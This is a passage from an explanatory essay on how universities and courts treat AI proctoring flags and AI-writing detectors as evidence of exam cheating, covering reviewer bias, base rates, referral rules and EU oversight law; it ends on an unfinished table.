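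Even if AI signals make proctors' decisions more alike, they don't necessarily make the process fairer. If all proctors followed a detector that wrongly flags one nationality more often than others, outcomes would depend on the test taker's nationality, though not on the proctor's. When Belzak and colleagues planted fake flags, proctors at first upheld far more of the flags on Chinese test takers than on Western ones.

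The nationality results come from professional proctors who judge strangers, so they may not carry over to instructors. If they do, the consequences for a student could be worse. Duolingo divides test takers among many proctors, so someone who fails one session may have a different proctor the next time. A university instructor reviews the same students throughout a course, so any bias would affect the same people in every exam.

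### One recording, two instructors

In an invented example, Marta and Joel teach separate 150-student sections of the same course and give the same exam, and Ines's recording appears in both sections. Both instructors review the highest-scoring fifth of recordings, but Marta gives sound a weight of 3 and Joel gives it a weight of 1.

| Step | Marta's section | Joel's section |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 61 | 34 |
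| Rank | 12th of 150 | 58th of 150 |
| Within the top fifth | Yes | No |
| Review | Watches the flagged clips | Never opens the session |
| Outcome | Suspects that Ines has a helper | No action |

Joel has never seen the recording, so he and Marta have not disagreed about anything in it. If he used Marta's weights, he might open it too.

Now suppose Joel opens Ines's session as part of a spot check. He listens for several minutes, hears no reply, and finds that Ines has an accommodation that lets her read aloud. He puts the chance that she cheated at 2%. Marta has heard only short clips of Ines reading a question aloud, which would sound the same if Ines were dictating it to a helper. She doesn't know about the accommodation and puts the chance at 30%.

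Marta could refer Ines under Alberta's standard, but Joel would have no reason to. Neither could take the case further under Florida State's higher standard, so Ines would have the same outcome in both sections, though Marta would still have misjudged the recording. If another of Ines's habits had raised Marta's estimate to 60%, the higher standard would no longer have made a difference.

Joel looks better in this example because Ines is honest. If she had been dictating questions to a silent helper who typed the answers on a phone, Marta's settings would have brought her recording to an instructor's attention and Joel's would not. Joel might even have listened for a reply, heard none and cleared her. From the different outcomes alone, we can tell that at least one instructor is treating the student wrongly, but not which one.

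### Consistency and discretion

Students who take the same exam have a strong claim to the same treatment. The choice between Marta's weights and Joel's doesn't depend on anything about Ines, nor does the choice between a fixed cut-off and the top fifth. A department could make these choices once for all sections of a course without losing anything an instructor knows about a particular student. Some departments at George Washington University had already tried to make assessment more uniform by requiring proctoring. They could also agree on the settings, though a poor choice would then affect every section.

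The case for discretion is stronger once someone opens the recording. One instructor at George Washington University, explaining a decision not to use proctoring, asked how they could penalize a student for looking away from the screen while caring for a child or an elderly person. A rule limiting how long a student may look away would treat that student the same as one reading notes. An instructor who knows the circumstances can tell the two apart, or at least ask the student what happened.

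But discretion only helps if the instructor relies on relevant knowledge, such as Ines's permission to read aloud, and not on a dislike of students who murmur. A written reason for each decision would make it easier to see which of the two led to a referral. Alberta requires written reasons from deans and other decision-makers, and a university could also ask instructors for a sentence or two.

Duolingo uses clear guidelines and calibration to make its proctors more consistent, and it has several proctors judge the same test taker. A university could similarly have a second instructor watch the recording before a referral, without knowing what the first one concluded. This could take little time. The University of Texas at Austin had 27 proctoring referrals in 2020–21, so spending an hour on each would have taken 27 hours across the university. A second review would protect some honest students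 from an unusually strict instructor, but it wouldn't catch the cheaters whom lenient instructors never refer.

Common rules for the software could also help. In *A Systematic-Narrative Review of Online Proctoring Systems*, Heinrich (2025) argues for open standards and notes concerns about how transparently the systems process data and reach decisions. A score of 61 in Proctorio has no obvious equivalent among the Low, Medium and High priorities in Respondus Monitor. An integrity office that receives referrals from both can't easily compare them, and a student who changes courses may be rated on a different scale.

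Making reviewers more consistent would not necessarily make them more accurate. A proctor whom Duolingo retrains for differing from the others could be the only one who notices a real pattern of cheating.

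## When is a flag enough to refer a student?

Universities often warn instructors that a flag doesn't prove cheating, but most of these warnings are about the final decision, not the referral. At many universities an instructor can therefore refer a student with only a flag and a video of the behaviour that triggered it. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how often the software flags honest students. The share of flagged students who are innocent may range from a minority with a precise detector to nine out of ten with a noisy one.

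### What universities require before a referral

The weakest rule is that a flag is not a finding of misconduct. Ohio State asks instructors who use Honorlock to state in the syllabus that its flags "do not constitute a determination of academic misconduct". Under the same notice, any suspicion of misconduct will go to the Committee on Academic Misconduct, so Ines can still be referred if a flag makes her instructor suspicious. The university also advises instructors to tell students that fidgeting and looking around are not cheating, so an instructor who takes that advice has little reason to refer her for glancing at a wall.

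Some universities want instructors to watch the recording before they refer a student. Rutgers' *Remote Proctoring Recommendations for Faculty* advises checking every flag before filing a report, because any sound or movement in the room can cause one, and needless reports make students anxious and strain the integrity process. Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Considerations for Using Online Proctoring Service* says that an accusation based on Proctorio will fail on appeal if it cites no specifics from the recording. Both rules guard against accusations based on unwatched flags, but an instructor can satisfy them by watching Ines's clip and reporting that she looked at the wall eleven times.

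A stronger rule is Chico State's warning not to rely on the flag alone when deciding a case. Several universities have similar rules for activity reports from Canvas, a widely used course platform:

- University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Canvas Quiz Logs* (2025) rules out the logs as the sole basis for deciding that a student committed misconduct.
- The integrity committee quoted in Chapman University's *Canvas Quiz Logs* recommends using them only as supporting evidence, and asks faculty to contact the committee beforehand.
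- University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas (myCourses): Using Course Data for Academic Integrity Concerns* goes furthest, warning instructors not to use the data directly to implicate a student.

Another approach is to separate the people who review recordings from the people who judge cases. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* describes how trained reviewers checked every student's identity but opened the rest of a Proctorio recording only if the risk score gave them reason to. If they suspected fraud, they sent an official report to an examination board, which investigated and decided the case. This second judgement was valuable, but the board worked from the reviewer's report and the same recording. If neither contained anything beyond the flagged behaviour, the board had no more evidence than the reviewer did. The university stopped using online proctoring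 from the 2022–23 academic year, except for some students whose programme requires them to study abroad.

The University of Memphis' *Academic Misconduct Flowchart* requires an instructor to first decide whether a violation is more likely than not. If the evidence doesn't indicate a violation, the instructor must not refer the student or lower the grade. Florida State applies a similar test after the instructor has talked with the student. Both rules set how sure the instructor must be, but neither specifies what kind of evidence is enough.

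Columbus State, a community college in Ohio, seems to have the strictest published rule for proctoring flags. Its *Respondus Monitor Flagging Equity Concerns* tells instructors not to use the software's video flags when they consider academic dishonesty, because some flags result from a student's room, skin tone or face covering. Instead, data from test scores should prompt instructors to review the video. Miami University, also in Ohio, suggests a similar order because instructors who turn on many proctoring settings can spend hours sorting through flags. They may find it easier to check the proctoring data after noticing something suspicious in the exam answers.

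Columbus State's approach of using scores to choose which videos to watch invites confirmation bias, because an instructor who opens a video after seeing a surprising score already suspects the student. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the college's request that instructors watch either every student's video or none.

| Requirement | University | Could an instructor refer Ines for the flagged glances alone? |
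|---|---|---|
| A flag is not a finding | Ohio State | Yes, if they seem suspicious |
| The instructor reviews flags before reporting | Rutgers | Yes, after watching them |
| The accusation cites specifics from the recording | Texas A&M University-Commerce | Yes, after describing them |
| The flag alone doesn't decide the case | Chico State | Apparently, since the rule concerns the decision |
| Reviewers report and a board judges | Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences | Yes, for the board to investigate |
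| A violation is more likely than not | University of Memphis | Only if the instructor thinks she probably cheated |
| Video flags play no part | Columbus State | Not because of the flag |

No university seems to have published a rule that lets proctoring flags count as evidence but requires corroboration before a referral. The University of Melbourne has such a rule, discussed below, for software that detects AI-written text.

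### What makes evidence independent

Evidence supports a flag only if it is independent of the flag. This means that, once we know whether the student cheated, the flag tells us nothing more about whether the other evidence will turn up. In symbols, for a flag F and further evidence E:

P(E | F, honest) = P(E | honest)

P(E | F, cheated) = P(E | cheated)

Rewatching a flagged glance fails this test. If the software flags Ines for looking at the wall, the video will almost certainly show her looking at the wall, whether she is honest or not. The instructor learns that the software detected a real movement, but very little about why she moved. A colleague who watches the same clip has the same problem. The recording is more useful when it also contains other evidence, such as a second voice or a sheet of notes.

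Many flags can also come from a single cause. Ines might receive a dozen flags for speaking and another dozen for looking away, all because she thinks aloud when a question is hard. An instructor who treats them as 24 separate signs of cheating will overestimate the evidence against her.

Even evidence from a different source may have the same cause as the flag. Suppose Ines's internet connection fails and she turns to look at her router. The camera flags the turn, and the Canvas log may record that she stopped viewing the quiz page when she opens her network settings. The log would then seem to confirm the flag, although the lost connection led to both. Chico State's *Interpreting the "Stopped Viewing the Quiz Page" Event in Canvas* warns that this log entry can appear for many legitimate reasons.

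A case that Christine Fair investigated for Georgetown University's honor council shows how easily instructors can mistake evidence they already have for new evidence. In *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating*, Fair (2023) recounts that software had flagged a student's eye movements in about a dozen online quizzes. Fair watched hours of the recordings, in which the student often looked up and to her right. The instructor had no other evidence at first. When Fair objected that people look away to think, the instructor replied that the student had looked away most on the quizzes with her lowest scores and had spent the most time on the questions where she looked away.

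Fair offered another explanation, that the student was trying and failing to remember the answers to the hardest questions. This explains the glances, the time and the low scores. The low scores may even count in the student's favour, since someone who looks up answers should usually get more of them right.

Fair also cites research in which people moved their eyes twice as often when searching long-term memory as when doing tasks that didn't need it. This is good evidence that honest students look away, though most of the research did not involve proctored exams. To judge how strongly a glance suggests cheating, an instructor would also need to know how often cheaters look away, which the research doesn't show. Fair concludes that universities should require other confirming evidence and clear students they have already found guilty on eye movements alone.

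### Phones, matching answers and oral follow-ups

A phone in a student's hand is much stronger evidence than another glance, because few honest students would hold one during a closed-book exam. In Tomas's case, a phone on the desk would also suggest what he was looking at, which the clip didn't show. But some exams permit phones. Amsterdam's students could keep one within reach, in flight mode, if they had to photograph handwritten answers at the end.

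A phone can also prove a smaller offence than the one the instructor suspects. Under the University of Cambridge's *How to investigate and sanction suspected academic misconduct* (2023), having an unauthorized phone in an exam is misconduct even if the student forgot it was there. A student who forgot a switched-off phone typically has to attend a session on academic integrity, write a reflection and apologize, while one who meant to use it typically faces penalties that include a mark of zero. An instructor who sees a phone should therefore say whether the recording supports a forgotten phone or an intent to use it.

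Matching answers don't depend on what the camera recorded, so they are good corroboration for a flag about looking away or talking, but they can still have an innocent explanation. The OIA, which reviews student complaints against universities in England and Wales, describes a case in *Academic misconduct* (2023) in which two students gave very similar answers in remote exams. The university's investigator thought it unlikely that they could have memorized and reproduced so much text. The students said they had studied together, and offered evidence that memorizing and reciting long passages was part of their faith and educational tradition.

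Both students also disclosed that they'd had access to a phone during the exam. They denied using it, but the university added cheating to the case and then rejected their appeals. The OIA upheld their complaint because they had raised valid grounds for appeal and the investigator had imposed a penalty the rules didn't allow. It did not decide whether they had colluded, but recommended that the university offer to reconsider the appeals.

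The University of Toronto's *Case 1025* (2021) concerns matching answers in an ordinary classroom test. An invigilator saw two students repeatedly move their heads towards each other, and the professor then found that their multiple-choice answers were identical. An expert who analysed the whole class's answers put the chance of misconduct at 70%, then raised it to over 90% after learning that the two had sat side by side. The panel still cleared the student before it, because it found the matching answers insufficient without clear and convincing evidence that he had tried to look at the other student's paper.

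The expert also couldn't tell who might have copied from whom. If any copying was by only one of the two, and no other evidence pointed to either, a 90% chance that someone cheated would mean only a 45% chance for each student. A figure for a pair of students can therefore make the case against one of them look much stronger than it is.

In an oral follow-up, an instructor or examiner asks the student to explain their answers. This tests knowledge rather than behaviour, so it is largely independent of a camera flag. The University of Cambridge lets examiners ask about the substance of the work in an investigative meeting, but not use the meeting to change the mark. Durham Students' Union's *Academic Misconduct* lists an oral interview as one step an exam board's chair can take when it is doubtful that the work is the student's own.

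Honest students can fail such an interview because they are nervous, struggle with spoken English or have forgotten the material, and a cheater can pass by studying beforehand. Cambridge lets investigators either give the student all the evidence in advance or give only a summary and hold the full evidence until the meeting. It notes that a summary may give more chances to check the student's account, but the meeting takes longer because the student needs time to take in the evidence.

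The interviewer can also misreport the student's answers. In one of the OIA's *Case Summaries*, a university claimed that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the full transcript showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms. In another, the OIA accepted a finding of misconduct partly because the university had considered the student's draft notes and written responses as well as the interview. A recording or transcript would let the integrity office check what was said in a failed interview.

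Students can sometimes record an innocent explanation before anyone suspects them. The University of Iowa's *What is a Flag?*, a guide for pharmacy students, explains that leaving for the bathroom will trigger a flag and asks students to note the time and submit an incident report after the exam. A report made that day is more convincing than the same explanation given weeks later, after an accusation, though a student who planned to cheat could submit one too.

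### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two quantities determine how much a flag should raise an instructor's suspicion. The base rate is the share of students who cheat in that exam. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the flag is among cheaters than among honest students:

likelihood ratio = P(flag | cheated) ÷ P(flag | honest)

The calculation is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a student cheated with the chance that they didn't. A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

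odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Each further piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio, which is how common the evidence is among cheaters divided by how common it is among honest students. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A second look at the same glance also leaves them roughly unchanged.

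The expert in the Toronto case in effect did this calculation. A 70% chance of misconduct is odds of 7 to 3, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. Learning where the students sat therefore multiplied the odds by about 3.9 or more.

Instructors tend to look only at the false-positive rate, which can mislead them. Conestoga College's *Evaluating Evidence* puts the rate for Turnitin's AI-writing detector at 1 in 100. It calls this very low but warns faculty that it still adds up to hundreds of false positives a term. If few students cheat, those false positives may outnumber the correct flags.

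### A precise detector and a noisy one

The examples below apply this to 10,000 exam sessions. The first three rows are assumptions, and the rest follows from them.

| | Precise detector | Noisy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat (assumed) | 2%, or 200 | 5%, or 500 |
| Cheaters whom the software flags (assumed) | 80%, or 160 | 60%, or 300 |
| Honest students whom the software flags (assumed) | 1%, or 98 | 30%, or 2,850 |
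| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 80 | 2 |
| Chance that a flagged student cheated | 62% | 10% |
| After a reviewer upholds the flag, at Duolingo's old rates | 75% | 16% |
| After a reviewer upholds the flag, at Duolingo's revised rates | 83% | 24% |

The last two rows use results from Duolingo's experiment with planted flags. Proctors upheld genuine flags 1.8 times as often as fake ones under the old guidelines and three times as often under the revised ones. The table applies these ratios to flags on cheaters and on honest students.

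The ratios are only an illustration, because they come from trained specialists judging typing flags, not instructors judging glances. They are uncertain even for Duolingo, because some of its genuine flags were probably false and the fake ones may have been unusually easy to reject.

With the precise detector, a flag alone makes cheating more likely than not. An instructor at Memphis who knew these figures could refer a student without watching the video, even though 98 of the 258 flagged students would be innocent. The balance of probabilities therefore isn't enough to explain why a university should forbid instructors to rely on a flag alone.

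A better reason is that instructors don't know these figures, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 0.5% of students cheated, a flag from the same precise detector would mean a 29% chance of cheating instead of 62%. Instructors can't see this difference from the dashboard.

With the noisy detector, even good review isn't enough to justify a referral. At Duolingo's revised rates, about three-quarters of the upheld flags would still be on honest students. To make cheating more likely than not, the instructor would need further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio above 3.2, or above 5.2 at the old rates.

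Suppose that 70% of cheaters and 20% of honest students would fail an oral follow-up. These figures are also assumptions, but the resulting ratio of 3.5 doesn't seem unreasonable for a short interview. If the reviewer upheld a student's flag at the revised rates and the student then failed the interview, there would be a 52.5% chance that the student had cheated. That is just enough for a referral at Memphis, but almost half of the students referred on this evidence would be innocent. A phone in the student's hand would probably have a much higher ratio, so it could be enough for a referral without an interview.

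Universities also describe the balance of probabilities differently, which affects cases like these. Conestoga tells faculty to file a report if misconduct was "more likely than not", but it also describes this standard as requiring no plausible or likely innocent explanation, which is stricter. A student with a 62% chance of having cheated meets the first description but could easily have a plausible innocent explanation. An instructor who applies the stricter test could rarely file a report for glances at a wall.

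### Does a referral only open an inquiry?

Some universities don't expect instructors to be more than half sure before they refer a student, because it is other people's job to find out what happened. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Reviewing & Reporting Alleged Violations* directs instructors who still suspect a violation after meeting the student to refer the matter and to tell the student that the conduct office makes the final decision. Cambridge invites anyone who suspects misconduct to report it, and the chair of examiners then decides whether to commission an investigation.

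This arrangement makes sense because an integrity office can treat students more consistently than dozens of instructors can, and it may be able to gather evidence that an instructor can't. If instructors must prove a case before they report it, some may drop well-founded suspicions or quietly lower a grade instead. Grand Valley State University forbids such private penalties. According to its *What to Expect When You are Accused of Academic Misconduct*, the conduct office reviews each report before it schedules any meeting with the student, and closes the case at that stage if there isn't enough evidence.

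The argument depends on that early check. If an office weighs the evidence within days and can close a weak case, a referral based on suspicion may do an innocent student little harm. At Ohio State, a hearing panel may be the first to weigh the evidence after the instructor, so Ines might face a hearing on the same suspicion.

A referral can also restrict a student before the case is decided. Students at St. John Fisher University in New York State can't drop a course while an integrity matter is pending, according to the university's *Academic Integrity Process for Faculty*. Cambridge warns that a student's degree classification may have to wait for the outcome. It also tells examiners not to inform a student of a referral to the disciplinary office until the papers are ready to send, because telling them earlier causes significant anxiety. Fair argues that even a report can devastate an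 innocent student and damage their trust in faculty.

An instructor also can't always take a referral back. Under Virginia Commonwealth University's *Standard Referral*, someone who comes to believe that their referral was improper can ask the conduct office to withdraw it, but the office decides whether to continue. That is sensible when a student has pressured the instructor, but it also means that an instructor who learns too late that Ines had permission to read aloud can't simply end the case.

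These burdens are a reason to do the easy checks first, though not to ignore a suspicion. Ines's instructor can listen to a longer stretch of the recording, look up her accommodations and ask her what she was doing, all without a referral. The instructor can then end the matter with a message like the University of Iowa's *Gentle Reminder (Misconduct Not Detected)*, which also suggests a quiet, well-lit room and a clear desk next time. Ines would learn why the software had flagged her.

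Suspicion alone is a reasonable standard for opening an inquiry if the inquiry does the student little harm. When it brings formal charges, delays or a hold on the student's record, the instructor should have evidence beyond the flagged behaviour.

### AI-writing detectors

Universities have faced the same problem with AI-writing detectors, which estimate how much of a text an AI model wrote. Conestoga College tells faculty to disregard Turnitin scores below 20% and treat higher ones as a reason to look for other evidence in the paper. The score alone doesn't meet the balance of probabilities standard, and faculty should file a report only if the evidence as a whole does.

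Australian Catholic University provides the clearest example of a rule that takes effect after referral. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence.

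According to Bergin, other documents indicated that staff had regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, Madeleine. In the meantime her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate position. The university acknowledged that some investigations had been too slow and said it had since made significant improvements. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

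The cases are hard to reconcile with the university's account of immediate dismissals. Even if a university never finds students guilty on a detector's score alone, it can harm them by referring them on that score and then taking months to examine the evidence. To prevent this, the rule against relying on the score alone has to apply to referrals too.

The University of Melbourne page *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* states that the detector's result can't be the only evidence in an allegation. Deputy vice-chancellor Gregor Kennedy told the student publication Farrago that staff must consider additional evidence before reporting a student. However, Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial* describes a student whom the university accused four months after she submitted an essay. The evidence was a Turnitin score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. Her hearing lasted about five minutes,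 and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

Inconsistent referencing technically counts as additional evidence, but plenty of students who write their own essays also reference badly, so it is probably about as common in honest work as in dishonest work. Staff can therefore easily satisfy a rule that requires only "additional evidence" without finding anything that makes the accusation more likely to be true. Universities could avoid this by asking staff to explain why the extra evidence would be unusual in honest work.

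Students accused of using AI can often defend themselves with drafts and editing histories, but Ines has no similar record of what she was thinking when she looked at a wall. It is therefore more important that the university carries the burden of proof in a proctoring case. Australian Catholic University's integrity officers have asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Southern Utah University's *Process Checklist for Suspected Academic Misconduct* forbids faculty to shift the burden of proof and requires those who rely on detection software to explain to the student how it works.

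### Missed cheating and extra work

Requiring corroboration before a referral lets some cheaters escape, because they leave no second piece of evidence. If Ines had dictated questions to a silent helper, the instructor might have found no phone, no matching answers and no reply on the recording, and the rule would have protected her. Students who plan carefully benefit most from the rule, and they might be more willing to cheat if they knew that a suspicious recording alone could never lead to a referral.

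The size of this loss depends on the detector. The next table continues the two examples, assuming a reviewer who upholds flags at Duolingo's revised rates (87% for cheaters and 29% for honest students). It compares referring every student with an upheld flag to referring only those who then fail an oral follow-up, at the failure rates assumed earlier.

| Per 10,000 exam sessions | Precise detector | Noisy detector |
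|---|---|---|
| Cheaters referred on an upheld flag | 139 | 261 |
| Honest students referred on an upheld flag | 28 | 827 |
| Cheaters referred after also failing an oral follow-up | 97 | 183 |
| Honest students referred after also failing an oral follow-up | 6 | 165 |

With the noisy detector, the extra requirement prevents about 660 wrong referrals but lets about 80 more cheaters go. Few people would object to that trade-off. With the precise detector, it prevents about 20 wrong referrals and lets about 40 more cheaters go. That choice is much less obvious, though a university could still accept it if it considered a wrong referral more than twice as bad as a missed cheater.

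The interviews also take time. At 20 minutes each, they would add up to about 360 hours per 10,000 sessions with the noisy detector and about 56 hours with the precise one. An instructor with 150 students and the noisy detector would spend over five hours on interviews after each exam, in addition to reviewing the flags. Some would probably skip the interviews and drop the suspicions, just as instructors who lack time already seem to drop flags they haven't opened.

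Melbourne's use of AI detectors shows what can happen when a university asks for more evidence without paying staff to gather it. A tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a thorough check for AI use takes about two hours. The tutor also described backlogs lasting months and pressure to refer fewer cases. This is one person's account, but the figures are plausible. Under those conditions, a strict evidence rule may reduce referrals because staff give up investigating rather than because they clear innocent students.

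Some ways to corroborate a flag take much less effort than an interview. An instructor can compare a student's answers with those of classmates, or check whether a flagged moment came just before a correct answer to a hard question. Doing this first would leave fewer students to interview. The instructor should act promptly, however, because quiz logs that could help clear a student may be deleted. Canvas keeps the logs of its older quiz format for only six months, according to the University of Saskatchewan.

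A university can use different rules for different flags. A flag for a second person at the keyboard may justify a referral once the instructor has confirmed it on video and ruled out an approved assistant, because few other innocent explanations remain. For looking away and background noise, Respondus and Tufts warn that false positives outnumber true ones, which suggests treating the detector as unreliable. An instructor whose only evidence is a glance or a noise should not refer the student.

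## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Universities write most of the rules on flags themselves, but some duties come from outside. EU data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require universities to assign competent people to oversee exam monitoring. In England, Wales and the US, a student's main protection is a fair procedure after the accusation. None of these rules sets out how accurate the review must be.

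### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a student could still give their own account, contest the decision and insist that a human look at the case.

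The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data-protection authorities, issued guidelines in 2018 on what counts as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. An organization can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result.

The table applies these criteria to Ines, whose suspicion score is 61.

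| What the university does | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The system gives a zero to everyone who scores 60 or more | Yes |
| The instructor gives those zeros without opening a recording | Yes, on the guidelines' reading, because the instructor only passes on the score |
| The instructor watches a ten-second clip and accepts the flag | Unclear, because the instructor could have dismissed the flag but didn't look at all the relevant data |
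| The instructor watches a longer stretch, looks up Ines's accommodations and still concludes that she cheated | No, although the instructor is wrong |

A referral is harder to classify than a grade of zero because it starts a process in which other people decide the outcome. A university could argue that the referral has no significant effect by itself. That argument is weaker if the referral stops the student from dropping the course or delays their degree.

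Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as behaviour. The EU's wording may change, since the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025.

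### The University of Amsterdam case

Dutch courts considered human review of proctoring flags in a case against the University of Amsterdam but didn't examine how well the review worked. Two student councils and a student sued the university in 2020 over its use of Proctorio, according to Cursor's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*. The district court ruled for the university on June 11.

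The students appealed and lost again. Eskens (2021), in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*, reprints much of the appeal judgment with a commentary. The students objected that the software monitored behaviour and might track eye movements. The university answered that the software only determined whether unusual behaviour could point to fraud, and that a visual check always followed. On that basis, the court found that the university had not collected or used more data than its purpose allowed.

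The visual check also helped the university justify recording so much. The students had suggested recording only now and then, or blurring part of the picture. The court said these alternatives would make it harder to establish afterwards whether a student had cheated, and that the check required the university to keep all the video, sound and screen data for a limited time.

In the reasoning that Eskens reprints, the judges don't discuss how many flags staff checked, how long they watched or how often they rejected a flag. They dismissed several of the students' objections for lack of concrete evidence. For example, the students suggested that a student's appearance might influence a teacher or proctor, but the court held that this possibility alone did not make the recordings sensitive data about race or religion. Students would struggle to prove such an influence because the university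 holds the records of how its staff review recordings.

The judgment also leaves the Article 22 question open. The provisions listed at its head concern the lawfulness of data processing, sensitive data and the right to private life, but do not include Article 22. The proceedings were preliminary, and the court tied its ruling to the pandemic, writing that an entirely different debate would arise if online exams stopped being necessary. Eskens thinks the court too readily treated online surveillance as equivalent to a supervised exam hall, but also considers several of the students' privacy arguments weak.

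A later Dutch ruling did consider how people handled a student's complaint. In October 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Proctorio's algorithm had not discriminated against a student at VU Amsterdam, another university in the city, but that the university had not handled her complaint with sufficient care, as VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) reports. The case concerned face detection at login, so it didn't involve reviewing a flag.

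### Is a suspicion score already a decision?

The EU Court of Justice came closer to addressing deference to automated results in December 2023, in a case about credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

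The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain its scoring to the applicant, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

A student accused after a high suspicion score could argue that the SCHUFA ruling covers their case. In both situations, a company's software turns personal data into a score and somebody else acts on it. Proctoring vendors say that they don't determine whether a student cheated, much as SCHUFA said that the bank decided. But an instructor who refers nearly every student with a red score draws strongly on that score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give this argument some support. They state that AI systems in education will often profile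 people and may lead to automated decisions under Article 22.

The university would have several answers. A suspicion score sums up what the software marked under the instructor's settings, rather than predicting behavior as a credit score predicts repayment. Most high scores lead at most to a look at the recording, and often not even that, judging by the Iowa audit. The gap in protection is smaller than with credit scores because a proctoring vendor usually processes the data on the university's behalf, so a student can demand an explanation from the university, though the university may not know the vendor's formula. Finally, the Court was ruling on scores that a third party uses to decide about a contract, which is a different kind of decision from a misconduct case.

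The ruling probably doesn't cover a score that only determines which recordings an instructor opens. It is much more likely to cover a score that instructors almost always follow when they impose a penalty, but a student would have to prove that they follow it. Showing that instructors usually agree with the flags isn't enough, because the flags may have been correct. Planting false flags to see whether instructors accept them would provide better evidence, but a student can't run that experiment on their own university.

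### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Its Annex III lists AI systems meant to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests as high-risk. According to the draft guidelines, this covers online and in-person exams, whether the software analyses them live or afterwards.

Some of the evidence in misconduct cases falls outside the category. The European Commission excludes software that checks homework or essays after submission, so a university that runs an AI-writing detector on essays would not have these duties. An activity log that only records when a student left the exam page may not involve AI at all, because it makes no inferences. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", in the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital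 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 14 applies to the provider, which here is the proctoring vendor. The vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
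- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output.

Vendors could have to change their proctoring dashboards to support the third ability, correct interpretation. An instructor who sees a red score of 61 with no explanation may take it for a 61% chance of cheating, and a vendor that doesn't correct this misunderstanding would struggle to show that it has enabled correct interpretation. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because reviewers can know about the bias and still have it, as students in Skitka's flight experiment did.

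Article 26 applies to the deployer, defined as a body "using an AI system under its authority", which fits a university. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An EU university therefore could not copy Chico State's arrangement, in which instructors review flags but training is optional, unless those instructors were already trained. "Support" could reasonably include time, so an instructor with 180 flags and one free hour arguably lacks support, but the Act doesn't specify hours or a maximum number of flags.

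When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to exam flags.

The draft guidelines also propose an exemption that could remove both duties from some reviews. In the European Commission's example, a human proctor notices a student looking away or typing oddly, then uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The Commission would not treat this system as high-risk, because it only improves "the result of a previously completed human activity".

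The example is hard to defend. The proctor's work isn't complete, since they have yet to decide whether to investigate. A person who already suspects a student is also especially likely to welcome a report that confirms the suspicion. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, even people who had already judged a case correctly often changed their minds after seeing a wrong AI assessment. The exemption also seems to conflict with the guidelines' statement that AI systems in education that profile people are always high-risk. Software that compares a student's typing with known cheating behaviour looks very much like profiling.

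The Commission may have changed the example since publishing the draft. It released the draft on May 19, 2026, and invited comments until June 23, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines wouldn't bind a court anyway. Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

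### When the oversight duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to exam monitoring from August 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their application to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of either article.

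By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards that vendors can follow to show compliance, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date. That standard covers the vendor's quality management.

Products already in use get more time, and some may never have to comply:

| Proctoring system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
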